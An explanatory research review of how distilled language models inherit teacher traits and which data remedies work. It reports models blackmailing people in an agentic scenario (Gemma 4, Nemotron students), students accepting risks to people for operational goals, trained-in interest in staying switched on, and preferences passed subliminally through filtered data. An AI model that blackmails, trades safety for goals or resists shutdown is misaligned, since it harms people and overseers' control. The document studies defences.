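A student of Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than the students of Gemma, so training on a chat model's answers doesn't by itself explain the result. The students of Gemma also showed more distress per character of output, so the greater chance of saying something sad in a longer output doesn't explain it either.

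Conmy also tested whether the student had learned that it was Gemma and then behaved as it expected Gemma to behave. Removing every answer that contained "Gemma", "Google" or one of four related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it remained just as distressed. The student was therefore not distressed because it identified as Gemma, though it could still have inferred a despairing character from the way Gemma writes.

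The Llama comparison in effect replaced every answer, and it lowered distress in a Qwen student. But in Google DeepMind's experiment, changing the teacher hardly affected distress in a Gemini student. Pretrained Gemini may already tend towards distress more than pretrained Qwen does, in which case calm answers to Olmo's prompts may not be enough to remove that tendency. The teachers also differed, and Gemma 3 may have had more distress to pass on than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Conmy did not try replacing only the answers to the most frustrating prompts, which would be the closest match to the role-play experiment.

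The extra judging passes may have helped so little because all three used the same judge, with different random settings. Feng and colleagues got more from changing the judge. An earlier model had already screened their data, which came from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, but about one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer judge with the same instructions rejected about half of a sample of those answers and 2% of a sample of the others. When they regenerated the data and screened it with the newer judge, students trained under the most restrictive setting named Catholicism about half as often. They ran this only once, but it suggests that a better judge can catch part of what passes a preference to the student.

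### Blackmail in open models

Conmy needed several attempts to transfer blackmail from a teacher to a student. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed almost every time its stated goal conflicted with the company's plans. After training on its answers, the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of trials. Llama 3.2 3B blackmailed no more often, but it could barely complete the test. In one version it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of all the characters, and in another, 28 of its 60 responses broke down into gibberish.

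Because of such failures, a low rate of the behaviour after deleting prompts or replacing their answers is little evidence that the remedy worked, unless the untreated student shows the behaviour. The Qwen student did engage with the scenario, though, so weakness may not explain its result.

Nemotron 3 Super, an already chat-trained 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, did pick up the behaviour. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 trials before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 afterwards, with three training runs ranging from 21 to 31%. Conmy then found 844 prompts related to role-play, 4.2% of the data. One student trained without these prompts, and another trained with their answers replaced by answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model that blackmailed in only 2% of its own trials.

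| Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers replaced with Qwen's | 8.7% |

Replacing the answers removed about four fifths of the increase, while deleting the prompts removed none. The 8.7% rate is still about four times Qwen's, but Nemotron's rate was already above Qwen's before training, so not all of the remainder comes from Gemma. Conmy calls this kind of replacement "rewriting".

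This is the best evidence so far that the Google DeepMind result isn't specific to Gemini. The pattern was the same even though the teacher and student came from different developers and the replacement answers came from a third. But both results involve the same trait, a similar scenario, and the same guess about which prompts to change.

Conmy could not replicate the date confusion result. None of the eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models tested doubted the date when summarising 64 documents from 2026. Three newer Gemini Flash models did not doubt it either, so the test may have been too weak. A reader of Google DeepMind's post tried two Gemma models and found some disbelief about the date, though not much more than in a Qwen model. The reader also asked the team to publish its prompts, which would allow a proper comparison.

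### Adding honest answers about China

The third experiment used a trait for which there were almost no prompts to delete. The teacher was the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses. The test had 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and a judge measured the share of documented facts that each model actively denied. The teacher denied about 44%, and the student, the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. Conmy chose Llama as the student because the pretrained Qwen model already showed a good deal of this censorship.

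A classifier flagged 4 of the 20,000 rollouts as containing content on sensitive Chinese topics. The student trained without those 4 still denied about 35% of the facts, so it must have learned to deny them from answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work by other researchers suggested that more general political content might be responsible, in which case the classifier's topic was too narrow.

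The dataset contained almost no relevant prompts, so Conmy added 660 new ones about China. A student trained with Qwen's answers to these prompts denied 48% of the facts, slightly more than its teacher did. When the answers came from Gemma 3, which is more honest on these subjects, the student denied about 5%. The training data still included the other 20,000 prompts with Qwen's answers.

This experiment adds new examples, so it doesn't directly compare deletion with replacement. It does show that about 3% of the training data can overcome what the other 97% teaches, at least on the tested subject. This is less surprising than the blackmail result, because the new prompts closely resemble the test questions, while a role-play between a wizard and an innkeeper doesn't resemble a company's inbox. The student may have learned to answer honestly about China but would still deny other things.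 Conmy compares this kind of repair to whack-a-mole because it fixes a behaviour without addressing its cause.

### Why a new answer does more than a gap

Deleting a prompt removes an example from the student's training data and puts nothing in its place. On similar prompts, the student then has to generalise from whatever else it learned, most of which came from the same teacher. Replacing the answer trains the student on a different way to respond to that kind of prompt, and every training pass over the replacement makes that response more likely.

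A toy model shows how this could produce the pattern in both studies. Suppose the student's tendency to blackmail, $s$, is an average of what its training answers suggest, with more weight on answers from situations that resemble the test in whatever way matters to the model. Let $W_R$ be the total weight of the role-play answers and $t_R$ the strength with which they suggest the trait. Let $W_O$ and $t_O$ be the same quantities for all other answers:

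$$s=\frac{W_R\,t_R+W_O\,t_O}{W_R+W_O}$$

Deletion sets $W_R$ to zero, which leaves $s=t_O$. Replacement with a model that lacks the trait sets $t_R$ to zero but keeps the weight $W_R$ in the denominator, which leaves

$$s=\frac{W_O}{W_R+W_O}\,t_O$$

If each of the 540 role-play prompts among 10,000 counts 100 times as much as any other prompt, together they hold 85% of the weight. If the teacher's role-play answers suggest the trait with strength 1 and its other answers with strength 0.8, the untreated student scores 0.97. Deleting the role-play prompts lowers the score to 0.80, and replacing their answers lowers it to 0.12. Using the teacher's answers only for the role-play prompts gives 0.85. These results resemble the four rows in Google DeepMind's comparison.

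The numbers are invented, and a neural network doesn't compute a weighted average like this. But the example shows that deletion can fail while replacement succeeds only if the selected prompts have influence far out of proportion to their number, and the teacher's remaining answers still lead the student towards the trait when nothing closer contradicts them. If the remaining answers were neutral, deletion would work too.

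### What resampling would put in the gap

Neither study resampled the teacher's answers, so what follows is inference. Resampling also keeps the selected prompts, but gives them new answers from the same teacher. In the toy model, it replaces $t_R$ with $r$, the trait strength of the answers the judge accepts. Resampling gives a lower score than deletion only if $r$ is less than $t_O$, meaning that the teacher's accepted answers to the selected prompts show less of the trait than its answers to everything else. With the numbers above, accepted answers at strength 0.4 would give a score of 0.46, about halfway between deletion and replacement, while a strength of 0.9 would give 0.89, which is worse than deletion.

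For blackmail, resampling would probably change very little, because a judge looking for blackmail accepts ordinary role-play. Many of the prompts presumably ask for role-play, so if the judge rejected all role-play, the teacher would have to refuse or answer out of character. The student would then learn to do the same when users want a story.

Resampling could do even less for the censorship data, because the classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 rollouts. With the rest unchanged, the student would almost certainly still deny about a third of the facts. Resampling has a better chance on the 660 added prompts. Qwen denied only 44% of the facts in the test, so repeated draws might produce honest answers to some questions. A developer could collect those answers and test whether they work as well as Gemma's. If they did, the honest examples the student needs would not have to come from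 a different model.

Resampling seems most promising for distress, because Gemma answers most prompts without showing any. If one answer to a prompt is despairing, the next sample may be calm. How much that would help depends on whether the calm answer is neutral or only mild enough to pass the judge. Conmy's filtered students became distressed after training on answers that had passed the judge, which suggests that many accepted answers aren't neutral in their effect.

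### Finding the prompts that matter

Google DeepMind says it chose most of its sets of prompts by guessing which might matter, with some help from another experiment in which it replaced the answers to one part of the Olmo dataset at a time. According to Conmy, who heard this from a member of the team, the researchers noticed role-play because one part with a large effect contained a lot of it. Conmy had not found the connection between role-play and blackmail obvious beforehand, and doubts that current AI systems could find such connections alone, though they might propose candidates and test them.

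Each candidate needs its own training run, and the search works only for traits the developer already knows about and can measure. A developer could avoid the search by replacing every answer, as in the experiments with Kimi and GLM, but would lose all of the original teacher's answers. The student might also pick up the new teacher's faults, since students in those experiments tended to follow whichever model had taught them.

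## Rewriting the teacher's answers with a different model

Replacing a teacher's answer discards whatever made the teacher worth learning from. To try to preserve those qualities, a second model can reword the answer instead. In Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* experiments, students still picked up the teacher's disposition with every rewriter tested. One rewriter also made some students much more willing to accept harm than the teacher's original wording did.

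### What the rewriter changes

The developer discards the teacher's wrong answers, has a second model reword the rest, and then discards any answers that the rewording made wrong.

Tang and Yen asked the rewriters for "a faithful paraphrase in your own words". On a first attempt, the rewriters dropped the final-answer line from 59 to 68% of the answers to one set of questions, so Tang and Yen added a sentence telling them to keep it. The instruction was the same for every teacher and didn't reveal which one had written the answer.

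Completely rewording an answer still leaves the teacher's priorities in place. If a teacher assessing a factory repair discusses the cost at length and the danger to staff in half a sentence, a faithful paraphrase does the same.

Information theory sets a limit on what this can do. Let $p_A(y\mid x)$ and $p_B(y\mid x)$ be the probabilities that two teachers give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns $y$ into $y'$. The reworded answers of teacher $A$ then have the distribution

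$$\tilde p_A(y'\mid x)=\sum_y p_A(y\mid x)\,R(y'\mid x,y)$$

and likewise for $B$. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that passing two distributions through the same random process cannot move them further apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_A\,\|\,\tilde p_B)\le \mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)$$

So rewording can't make two teachers easier to tell apart, at least before the second correctness check, which may introduce differences of its own. But it is guaranteed to make them indistinguishable only if the rewriter's output doesn't depend on the teacher's answer, which amounts to replacing the answer. The inequality also doesn't limit how strongly the remaining difference affects a student, so a small difference in the text can still produce a large difference in behaviour.

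### Two teachers and one set of science questions

Tang and Yen trained a harm-avoiding and a harm-accepting teacher from Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher was trained to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting teacher to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searched for a small disturbance to the model's internal activations that pushed it towards the unwanted continuation, and the model learned to produce the wanted one despite the disturbance.

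The training changed the harm-accepting teacher much more than the harm-avoiding one. On ManagerBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent must choose between its operational goal and people's safety, the unmodified model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The three models did not differ significantly in knowledge, in following instructions or in refusing harmful requests.

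All the teachers then answered science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every teacher answered correctly, which left 6,943 of 16,364. They trained three students from different model families on the answers: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B, and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

In one test scenario, an AI that manages delivery vans can halve delivery times by using routes that carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed nearly the same benefits and risks, but the harm-avoiding teacher's student kept the safe routes, while the harm-accepting teacher's student chose the faster ones, partly because leading companies had already done so. One of the 22 training scenarios had taught the harm-accepting teacher to accept a practice because it was common, though its student had seen only the teacher's science answers. The similar reasoning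 could be a coincidence, since this is a single example.

The overall imprinting gaps are harder to dismiss. Each is the harm avoidance of the harm-avoiding teacher's student minus that of the harm-accepting teacher's student. The gap was 27.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.2 for Ministral and 23.5 for Granite, compared with 31.4 between the teachers. Retraining with different random seeds gave gaps from 18.7 to 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7 to 23.5 for Granite, so the first figures given for these two models are the highest in their ranges.

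A second pair of teachers, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, produced gaps of only about 14, 6 and 0.3 points, and Tang and Yen did not find out why. Students of the different Qwen3 teachers showed no consistent order in how often they complied with harmful requests. The students inherited a fairly specific disposition, a willingness to accept a risk to people for the sake of an operational goal.

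### The gap after rewriting

Each of the three student models, before any training, then served as a rewriter for the Qwen3 teachers' answers. The harm-avoiding teacher's student remained significantly more cautious than the harm-accepting teacher's student in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. Subtracting the published changes in harm avoidance gives the size of the gap, in percentage points:

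| Student | No rewriting | Ministral rewrites | Granite rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.2 | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

When Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, Granite's gap was 22.2 points, almost as large as without it.

Some of these reductions may be noise. Retraining without rewriting produced a range of gaps that includes 26.5 and 22.2 points, and the gaps of 17.3 and 14.7 points are just below that range. Granite's drop to 7.3 is too large to be noise. Ministral's drop to 3.7 looks large too, but the researchers didn't retrain that student with other seeds.

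Both large drops occurred when the rewriter and the student were the same model. A model gives high probability to text it could have written itself, so training on such text produces a small loss and changes the model less. That might explain the drops, but Ministral still gained 6 to 8 points on held-out questions after training on its own rewordings, so it evidently learned the science while picking up much less of the disposition.

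### What the rewriter adds

A smaller gap isn't enough, because the target is the student of the unmodified teacher. By that standard, rewriting did badly. The table shows how often each student avoided harm:

| Student | Target: unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Same answers, Ministral rewrites | Same answers, Granite rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 20.1% |
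| Ministral-8B | 25.1% | 18.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 32.8% |

Only the Granite student moved towards the target, and at best it covered a little over a quarter of the distance. The other two students became less cautious than they were with no remedy.

The rewriter itself caused much of the damage. When Ministral reworded answers from the unmodified teacher, which had no planted disposition, the Qwen2.5-7B student's harm avoidance rate fell from 45.6% to 20.8%. The other two students' rates fell by 13 and 7 points. When Granite reworded the same answers, the Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral students' rates rose by 8 and 7 points, and the Granite student's rate barely changed.

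Ministral is the least cautious of the three models, avoiding harm in only 14.0% of scenarios, so its students may have picked up some of that lack of caution. The same explanation doesn't work for Granite, which avoids harm less often than Qwen2.5-7B (24.1% against 35.3%) but still made the Qwen2.5-7B student more cautious when it reworded the answers. A developer therefore can't choose a safe rewriter just by testing how cautious the rewriter is.

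Comparing students whose answers went through the same rewriter removes the rewriter's influence and leaves the teacher's. Without rewriting, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the unmodified teacher avoided harm 14.6 percentage points more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The difference was 12.9 points after Ministral reworded the answers and 33.7 after Granite did. Rewording can't have made the two sets of answers easier to tell apart, so the Qwen student seems to have reacted more strongly to a difference that was no larger. The gap between students disappeared in one pairing, where Ministral reworded answers for Ministral students and both avoided harm in about 12% of scenarios.

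A rewriter that has been given a bias can pass it on even if the text argues for the opposite. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about a software update. A judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano was then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Compared with a student trained on paraphrases written without the system prompt, it named dolphins as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often. Elephants and wolves rose by only 2 or 3 points, and the rise for owls could have been due to chance.

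The researchers then gave the model that preferred dolphins sentences criticizing them, including one about their "bloated appearance". The model paraphrased the sentences faithfully, yet the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. An unbiased model's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result. Softened criticism is also unlikely to explain it, since a second judge and a manual check found softening in only about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

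The rewriter and the student in Gisler and colleagues' experiment were copies of the same model, so their result is most clearly a reason not to use a biased copy of the student as the rewriter. It doesn't conflict with the small gaps Tang and Yen found when a model rewrote for itself, because their rewriters were unmodified models with no planted disposition to add.

A third experiment varied only the rewriter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started with answers by GPT-4.1 that expressed concern for animals or an interest in staying switched on. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote them to make the reasons for the trait more explicit. The student showed both traits less strongly after training on its own versions than on GPT-4.1's, a difference in the same direction as the Ministral and Granite results.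 However, the rewriting was meant to strengthen the traits, and GPT-4.1 may simply have been better at that.

### Why the wording survived

Rewriting should work if the trait depends on divergence tokens, which occur where two teachers would choose different next words. Tang and Yen found them at about 2% of positions. Most had no visible connection with safety, such as "spread" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "outcome" and "hold" in the opposite teacher's. The word "how" was a divergence token 35% of the time in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

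After Qwen2.5-7B reworded the answers, over 90% of the words from the divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new text. Science answers are full of technical terms, symbols and fixed phrases, which a rewriter can't change much without changing the meaning. The researchers also showed the reworded answers to both teachers and recorded which word each would have chosen next. Between 63% and 66% of the words from the original divergence positions were divergence tokens in the new text too.

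That figure shows that the reworded answers still had many places where the teachers disagreed about the same words, but not that the original disagreements had survived, because the researchers matched words by identity and not by position. For comparison, they picked other occurrences of the same words at places where the teachers had agreed, and 38% and 55% of those picks counted as divergence tokens after rewording. However, when a word had no other occurrence, they substituted a random word, which they did for 41% of the picks from one teacher and 20% from the other. If these substitutes behaved like the random words in a separate control, which rarely became divergence tokens, then about 60% and 66% of the genuine same-word picks would have become divergence tokens, nearly the same as for words from real divergence positions.

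A more direct test kept the divergence tokens in the text but excluded them from the training loss, so the student saw them as context but wasn't trained to produce them. This cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points (29%) for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 points (59%) for Granite. When the same number of randomly chosen positions was excluded instead, the gap was only slightly smaller for Qwen, at 27.1 points, and larger for Granite, at 26.1.

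The evidence that these few positions matter is good for Granite but weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, because retraining alone had produced a gap as low as 18.7. Qwen2.5-7B's gap also shrank mostly because the harm-avoiding teacher's student became less cautious. The harm-accepting teacher's student, the one that needed to improve, only went from 31.0 to 31.7%. The corresponding Granite student improved from 28.1 to 36.8%, about half of the distance to its target.

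The researchers needed both teachers to find the tokens. A developer who has only the teacher with the unwanted trait could compare it with a version from before the trait appeared, if one exists, but nobody in these experiments tried masking tokens found this way.

Even in Granite, about 40% of the gap remained without any direct training on divergence tokens. Some of it may have come through the reasoning and the choice of points, which a paraphrase also preserves. The teacher also doesn't have to write the answers for its trait to transfer. In a separate experiment, each student wrote its own answers, and a teacher only supplied probabilities for the words the student had used. For Qwen2.5-7B, students scored by the harm-avoiding teacher ended up 7.4 points more cautious than those scored by the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite, the difference was 9.1 points.

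### Paraphrased questions and paraphrased answers

Subliminal learning from lists of numbers looks much easier to disrupt. Schrodi and colleagues report that "prompt paraphrasing", which rewords the questions given to the teacher, mostly suppresses it. Transfer dropped even when the biased teacher did the rewording. But the teacher's numbers, including every divergence token, were left unchanged, so this result is not evidence that rewriting the teacher's answers works.

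One possible reason is that a divergence token is defined by the text before it, so a new question changes the context in which the student learns every number. The experiment tested whether the student must see the same question as the teacher, not whether it can inherit a trait from reworded answers. Gisler and colleagues trained a student on paraphrased answers, shown with the prompts that had produced them, and preferences passed to the student.

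Paraphrasing the prompts also works less well with richer data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teachers that preferred a particular animal write step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed wrong solutions and mentions of the animal, then trained students with the same base model as the teacher. In many configurations, students still acquired the preference after training on paraphrased prompts. Without any remedy, the average probability of naming the animal rose by 13.3 percentage points in a Gemma model and by about 1 point or less in the others.

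The type of data explains part of the contrast. Almost any number could come next in a list of random numbers, and divergence tokens are more common there than in the science answers. Because the list contains no argument, only the choice of numbers can carry a preference. A worked solution gives the teacher less freedom in wording, but the teacher still decides what to explain and how to justify it, and those decisions may also carry a preference. Changing the wording or its context therefore disrupts most of the signal in the number list, but perhaps only part of it in the solution.

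The relation between teacher and student also matters. A signal that works only in models with the same starting weights should be fragile, because it depends on details of one network. That may be why Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from two model families also disrupted transfer, as signals from different networks may not reinforce each other. The dispositions in *Imprinting* had already transferred from one base model to another before any rewriting, so they probably depend less on such details. Mixing data from two harm-accepting teachers from different developers might therefore not reduce transfer at all, though nobody has tried it with this disposition.

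Preferences planted on purpose can be even harder to remove. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that they survived even when another model paraphrased every answer. It is disputed whether such data were ever free of hints about the target, because Gisler and colleagues say that recognisable associations with it slipped past the filters in the group's earlier work.

Yanagisawa and colleagues got better results by leaving the data alone and changing the training. Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$:

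$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_0\,\|\,\theta)$$

The second term grows as the student's next-token probabilities move away from those of the untrained model $\theta_0$. Its weight $\lambda(t)$ is constant for the first of three passes over the data and then falls to zero. On the mathematics solutions, this penalty reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.9 points, but reduced the average gain in mathematics accuracy only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well. These results cover only animal preferences and one stylistic trait, and the teacher and student shared a base model in the animal experiments. It is therefore unclear whether the method would stop a disposition like the one in *Imprinting*.

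### Rougher rewriting

The problem may be that the rewriter stays too close to the teacher's answers. A rewrite that keeps 90% of the distinctive words has not changed much. One experiment tried a far more drastic approach.

In Ziqian Zhong's *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, students trained on another model's answers often began to claim that model's identity. For example, OLMo-3-32B identified as GPT in 70.5% of its replies after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after training on answers by people. Zhong then radically changed the language and formatting of the answers in a "caveman" test, described in the follow-up post *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*. This removed almost all the identity transfer in two of three students, but the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept a substantial part of it.

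So heavy rewriting can remove a trait that passes through style. But a student trained on caveman answers presumably learns to write like a caveman, which few developers would accept. Claiming a name is also a much shallower trait than accepting harm, and the DeepSeek result shows that even the name claim can survive rewriting in some students.

Asking the original teacher to write in a different style is not a substitute for rewriting its answers with a different model. In the follow-up post, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitated one another, either by name or from three anonymous examples. A classifier confirmed that their answers had moved towards the imitated model's style, and the students' own writing moved the same way. But on average, students claimed the imitated model's identity only 0.3 points more often than after training on the same teacher's normal answers,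 and they still claimed to be the actual writer 17.7 points more often than after training on human-written data. Something that identifies the teacher therefore survived the change of style. DeepSeek was again a partial exception, mainly when Gemini was the imitator.

A rewriter can also be used to change the content deliberately. de la Fuente and Conmy rewrote their animal-welfare answers to keep the practical recommendation but replace the reasons about animal suffering with practical ones. For example, advice on pest control might stay the same but be justified by cost. Students trained on these answers expressed less concern for animals than students trained on the originals. In the self-preservation data, the equivalent edit removed the model's personal stake in staying on. The trait was weaker there too, although the edited answers still included the argument that a shutdown would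 lose useful context.

A developer would want this sort of rewriting for a despairing sentence or a cynical justification, but it requires knowing what to remove. In both cases the trait was visible in the answers because GPT-4.1 had written them from a description of the trait. The science answers in *Imprinting* had no such passages, and an instruction to remove any acceptance of harm would have left most of them unchanged.

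### Replacing some answers, or training again afterwards

Tang and Yen also tried replacement on the same questions, using the unmodified teacher's answers in place of the harm-accepting teacher's. Harm avoidance rose in both students they tested:

| Share of answers from the unmodified teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
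| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

Replacing a quarter of the answers moved the Qwen2.5-7B student 57% of the way to the target and the Granite student 43%. With half replaced, the Qwen2.5-7B student no longer differed significantly from one trained only on the unmodified teacher's answers. The Granite student reached that point with three quarters replaced. The peak at 75% is probably noise, since retraining the same student sometimes changed its harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points.

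The replaced answers weren't chosen for their content, so this disposition seems to be spread through the data, unlike the blackmail in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, which fell sharply after a few role-play prompts were given fresh answers. The model that wrote the replacements was the teacher itself, before it acquired the disposition. A developer who has kept such a version can replace answers without losing much of the teacher's ability, and accuracy on held-out questions did not change significantly at any mixture. If the teacher had the trait from the start, there is no earlier version without it to use.

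The last option is to let the student inherit the disposition during distillation and train it away later. Tang and Yen tried this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. With 5,000 general safety pairs, the harm-accepting teacher's students improved from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.1% to 65.5% for Granite. The unmodified teacher's students also improved, to 52.1% and 72.5%, and stayed ahead. Pairs written specifically about trade-offs between safety and goals didn't close the gap either.

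For Granite, the remaining difference may matter less than the level the student reached. After DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's student was well above the 44.7% that the unmodified teacher's student had reached without DPO. Some of that was general caution, because the student also took the practical option less often in test scenarios where only property was at risk (75% of the time, down from 93%). The Qwen2.5-7B student stayed below its target.

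Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from the same safety dataset made all four students much less safe. They avoided harm in less than 8% of scenarios and complied with more harmful requests than before.

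## Traits that fine-tuning brings out rather than teaches

Every remedy so far changes the text a student learns from, which can help only if the trait comes from that text. The student may instead have learned the trait earlier, in pretraining or the stage that often follows it, and show it only after SFT has turned it into an assistant that answers questions. In that case, deleting, resampling or rewording the teacher's answers should do little, because almost any set of usable answers will turn the student into an assistant.

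Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created a small example of this in *Behavioral Couplings*. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictitious character called Ducky, who explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships, and trained a model on them along with ordinary web text. The model showed neither behaviour at that point. They then fine-tuned it on science answers in the rubber-duck style. These answers contained nothing about friendship, but the model began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the fine-tuning data appeared in 23 to 93% of responses. It appeared in no responses when the models had the same fine-tuning without the earlier documents.

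A judge looking for hostility to friendship would have passed every one of those science answers. But the trigger was narrow, since fine-tuning on a different style or preference brought out the hidden behaviour in at most 10% of responses. A developer who reworded the answers to remove the duck would therefore probably have prevented the problem. Rewording would not work if the trigger were simply answering like an assistant, because the reworded answers would still do that.

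### Seven behaviours in a small Olmo

Rosser and Lee seem to have encountered this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), when they tried to remove seven behaviours from a low-cost imitation of Olmo 3. Other developers' models wrote Olmo's SFT answers, so this is a case of distillation, although nobody had planted the behaviours or tried to pass them on.

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo after mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

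$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. Rosser and Lee used a rank of 64. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They trained on a 1% sample of Olmo's SFT set, about 25,000 examples.

The behaviours were:

- using bold and other structured formatting
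- arguing both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's responses to 100 questions for each behaviour. Rosser and Lee tried four families of methods to find the training examples responsible for each behaviour.

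- An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and scored it from −5 to 5.
- A probe, meaning a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, learned to separate invented responses with and without the behaviour, then scored the training examples.
- Activation methods measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on questions that draw out the behaviour, and looked for training examples on which the activations had shifted in the same direction.
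- EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, estimated how much each example had influenced the behaviour.

The last method approximates an influence function. For a training example $z$ with loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ and a measure of behaviour $f(\theta)$, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. A positive value predicts that giving $z$ slightly more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

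For each method and behaviour, Rosser and Lee deleted the highest-scoring 10% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with deleting a random 10%, then did the same with 25%. Deleting 10% rarely beat the random baseline except for refusal, and deleting 25% was not much better. The probe's apparent success in removing ethical frameworks came from a failed training run. That model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so it had hardly become an assistant.

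By contrast, deleting the examples identified by either the judge or the probe reduced refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of those examples to a training set of coding problems, the model began refusing, although training on the coding problems alone had not raised refusal.

### Why selected deletion looked like random deletion

Much of what SFT changed was whether the model answered the question. The mid-trained model often lost focus, and only 14.5% of its responses counted as usable answers from an assistant. After the small SFT run, 49% did. Suppose a behaviour shows up in 60% of usable answers and never elsewhere, both before and after SFT. Writing $a$ for the share of usable answers and $c$ for the share of those that show the behaviour, the measured rate is

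$$r=a\,c$$

which rises from 8.7% to 29.4% although $c$ never changed. The 60% is invented, but the example shows how SFT can appear to teach something it only makes visible. Deleting training examples then lowers $a$, whichever examples they are. Rosser and Lee saw this pattern when they deleted more and more data for the both-sides behaviour. The curve for the judge's choices fell together with the curve for random ones and never dropped below it.

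Training on narrow slices of the data supports the same reading. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems and another fine-tuned only on reasoning and science problems both still showed most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of arguing both sides. Bold formatting and validation of feelings appeared more weakly.

If any large enough part of the dataset brings out a behaviour, no single part is responsible. Google DeepMind makes this point about data attribution in general, saying that estimating the effect of removing a few examples is useful when a behaviour depends on those examples, but badly suited to a behaviour that many different subsets can each produce.

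Rosser and Lee also tested the mid-trained model directly. They started its reasoning with "Okay," which is how it often began anyway, and scored only usable answers. Both changes brought its behaviours as a group closer to the fine-tuned model's, and closed the gap entirely for some. A gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validation of feelings, the three behaviours that coding problems had restored least.

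In another test, they cut off a response from the published Olmo model just before it showed a behaviour and had both that model and the mid-trained one continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours too, except for refusal and validation of feelings, which SFT seems to have taught. The test may make the explanation look somewhat stronger than it is, because almost any model is likely to give the other side of an argument after a passage that begins by weighing one side.

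### Removing every trace of bold

Bold text is about the easiest trait to detect, because pairs of asterisks mark it. Rosser and Lee stripped the asterisks out of the training data and retrained, but the share of answers using bold did not fall.

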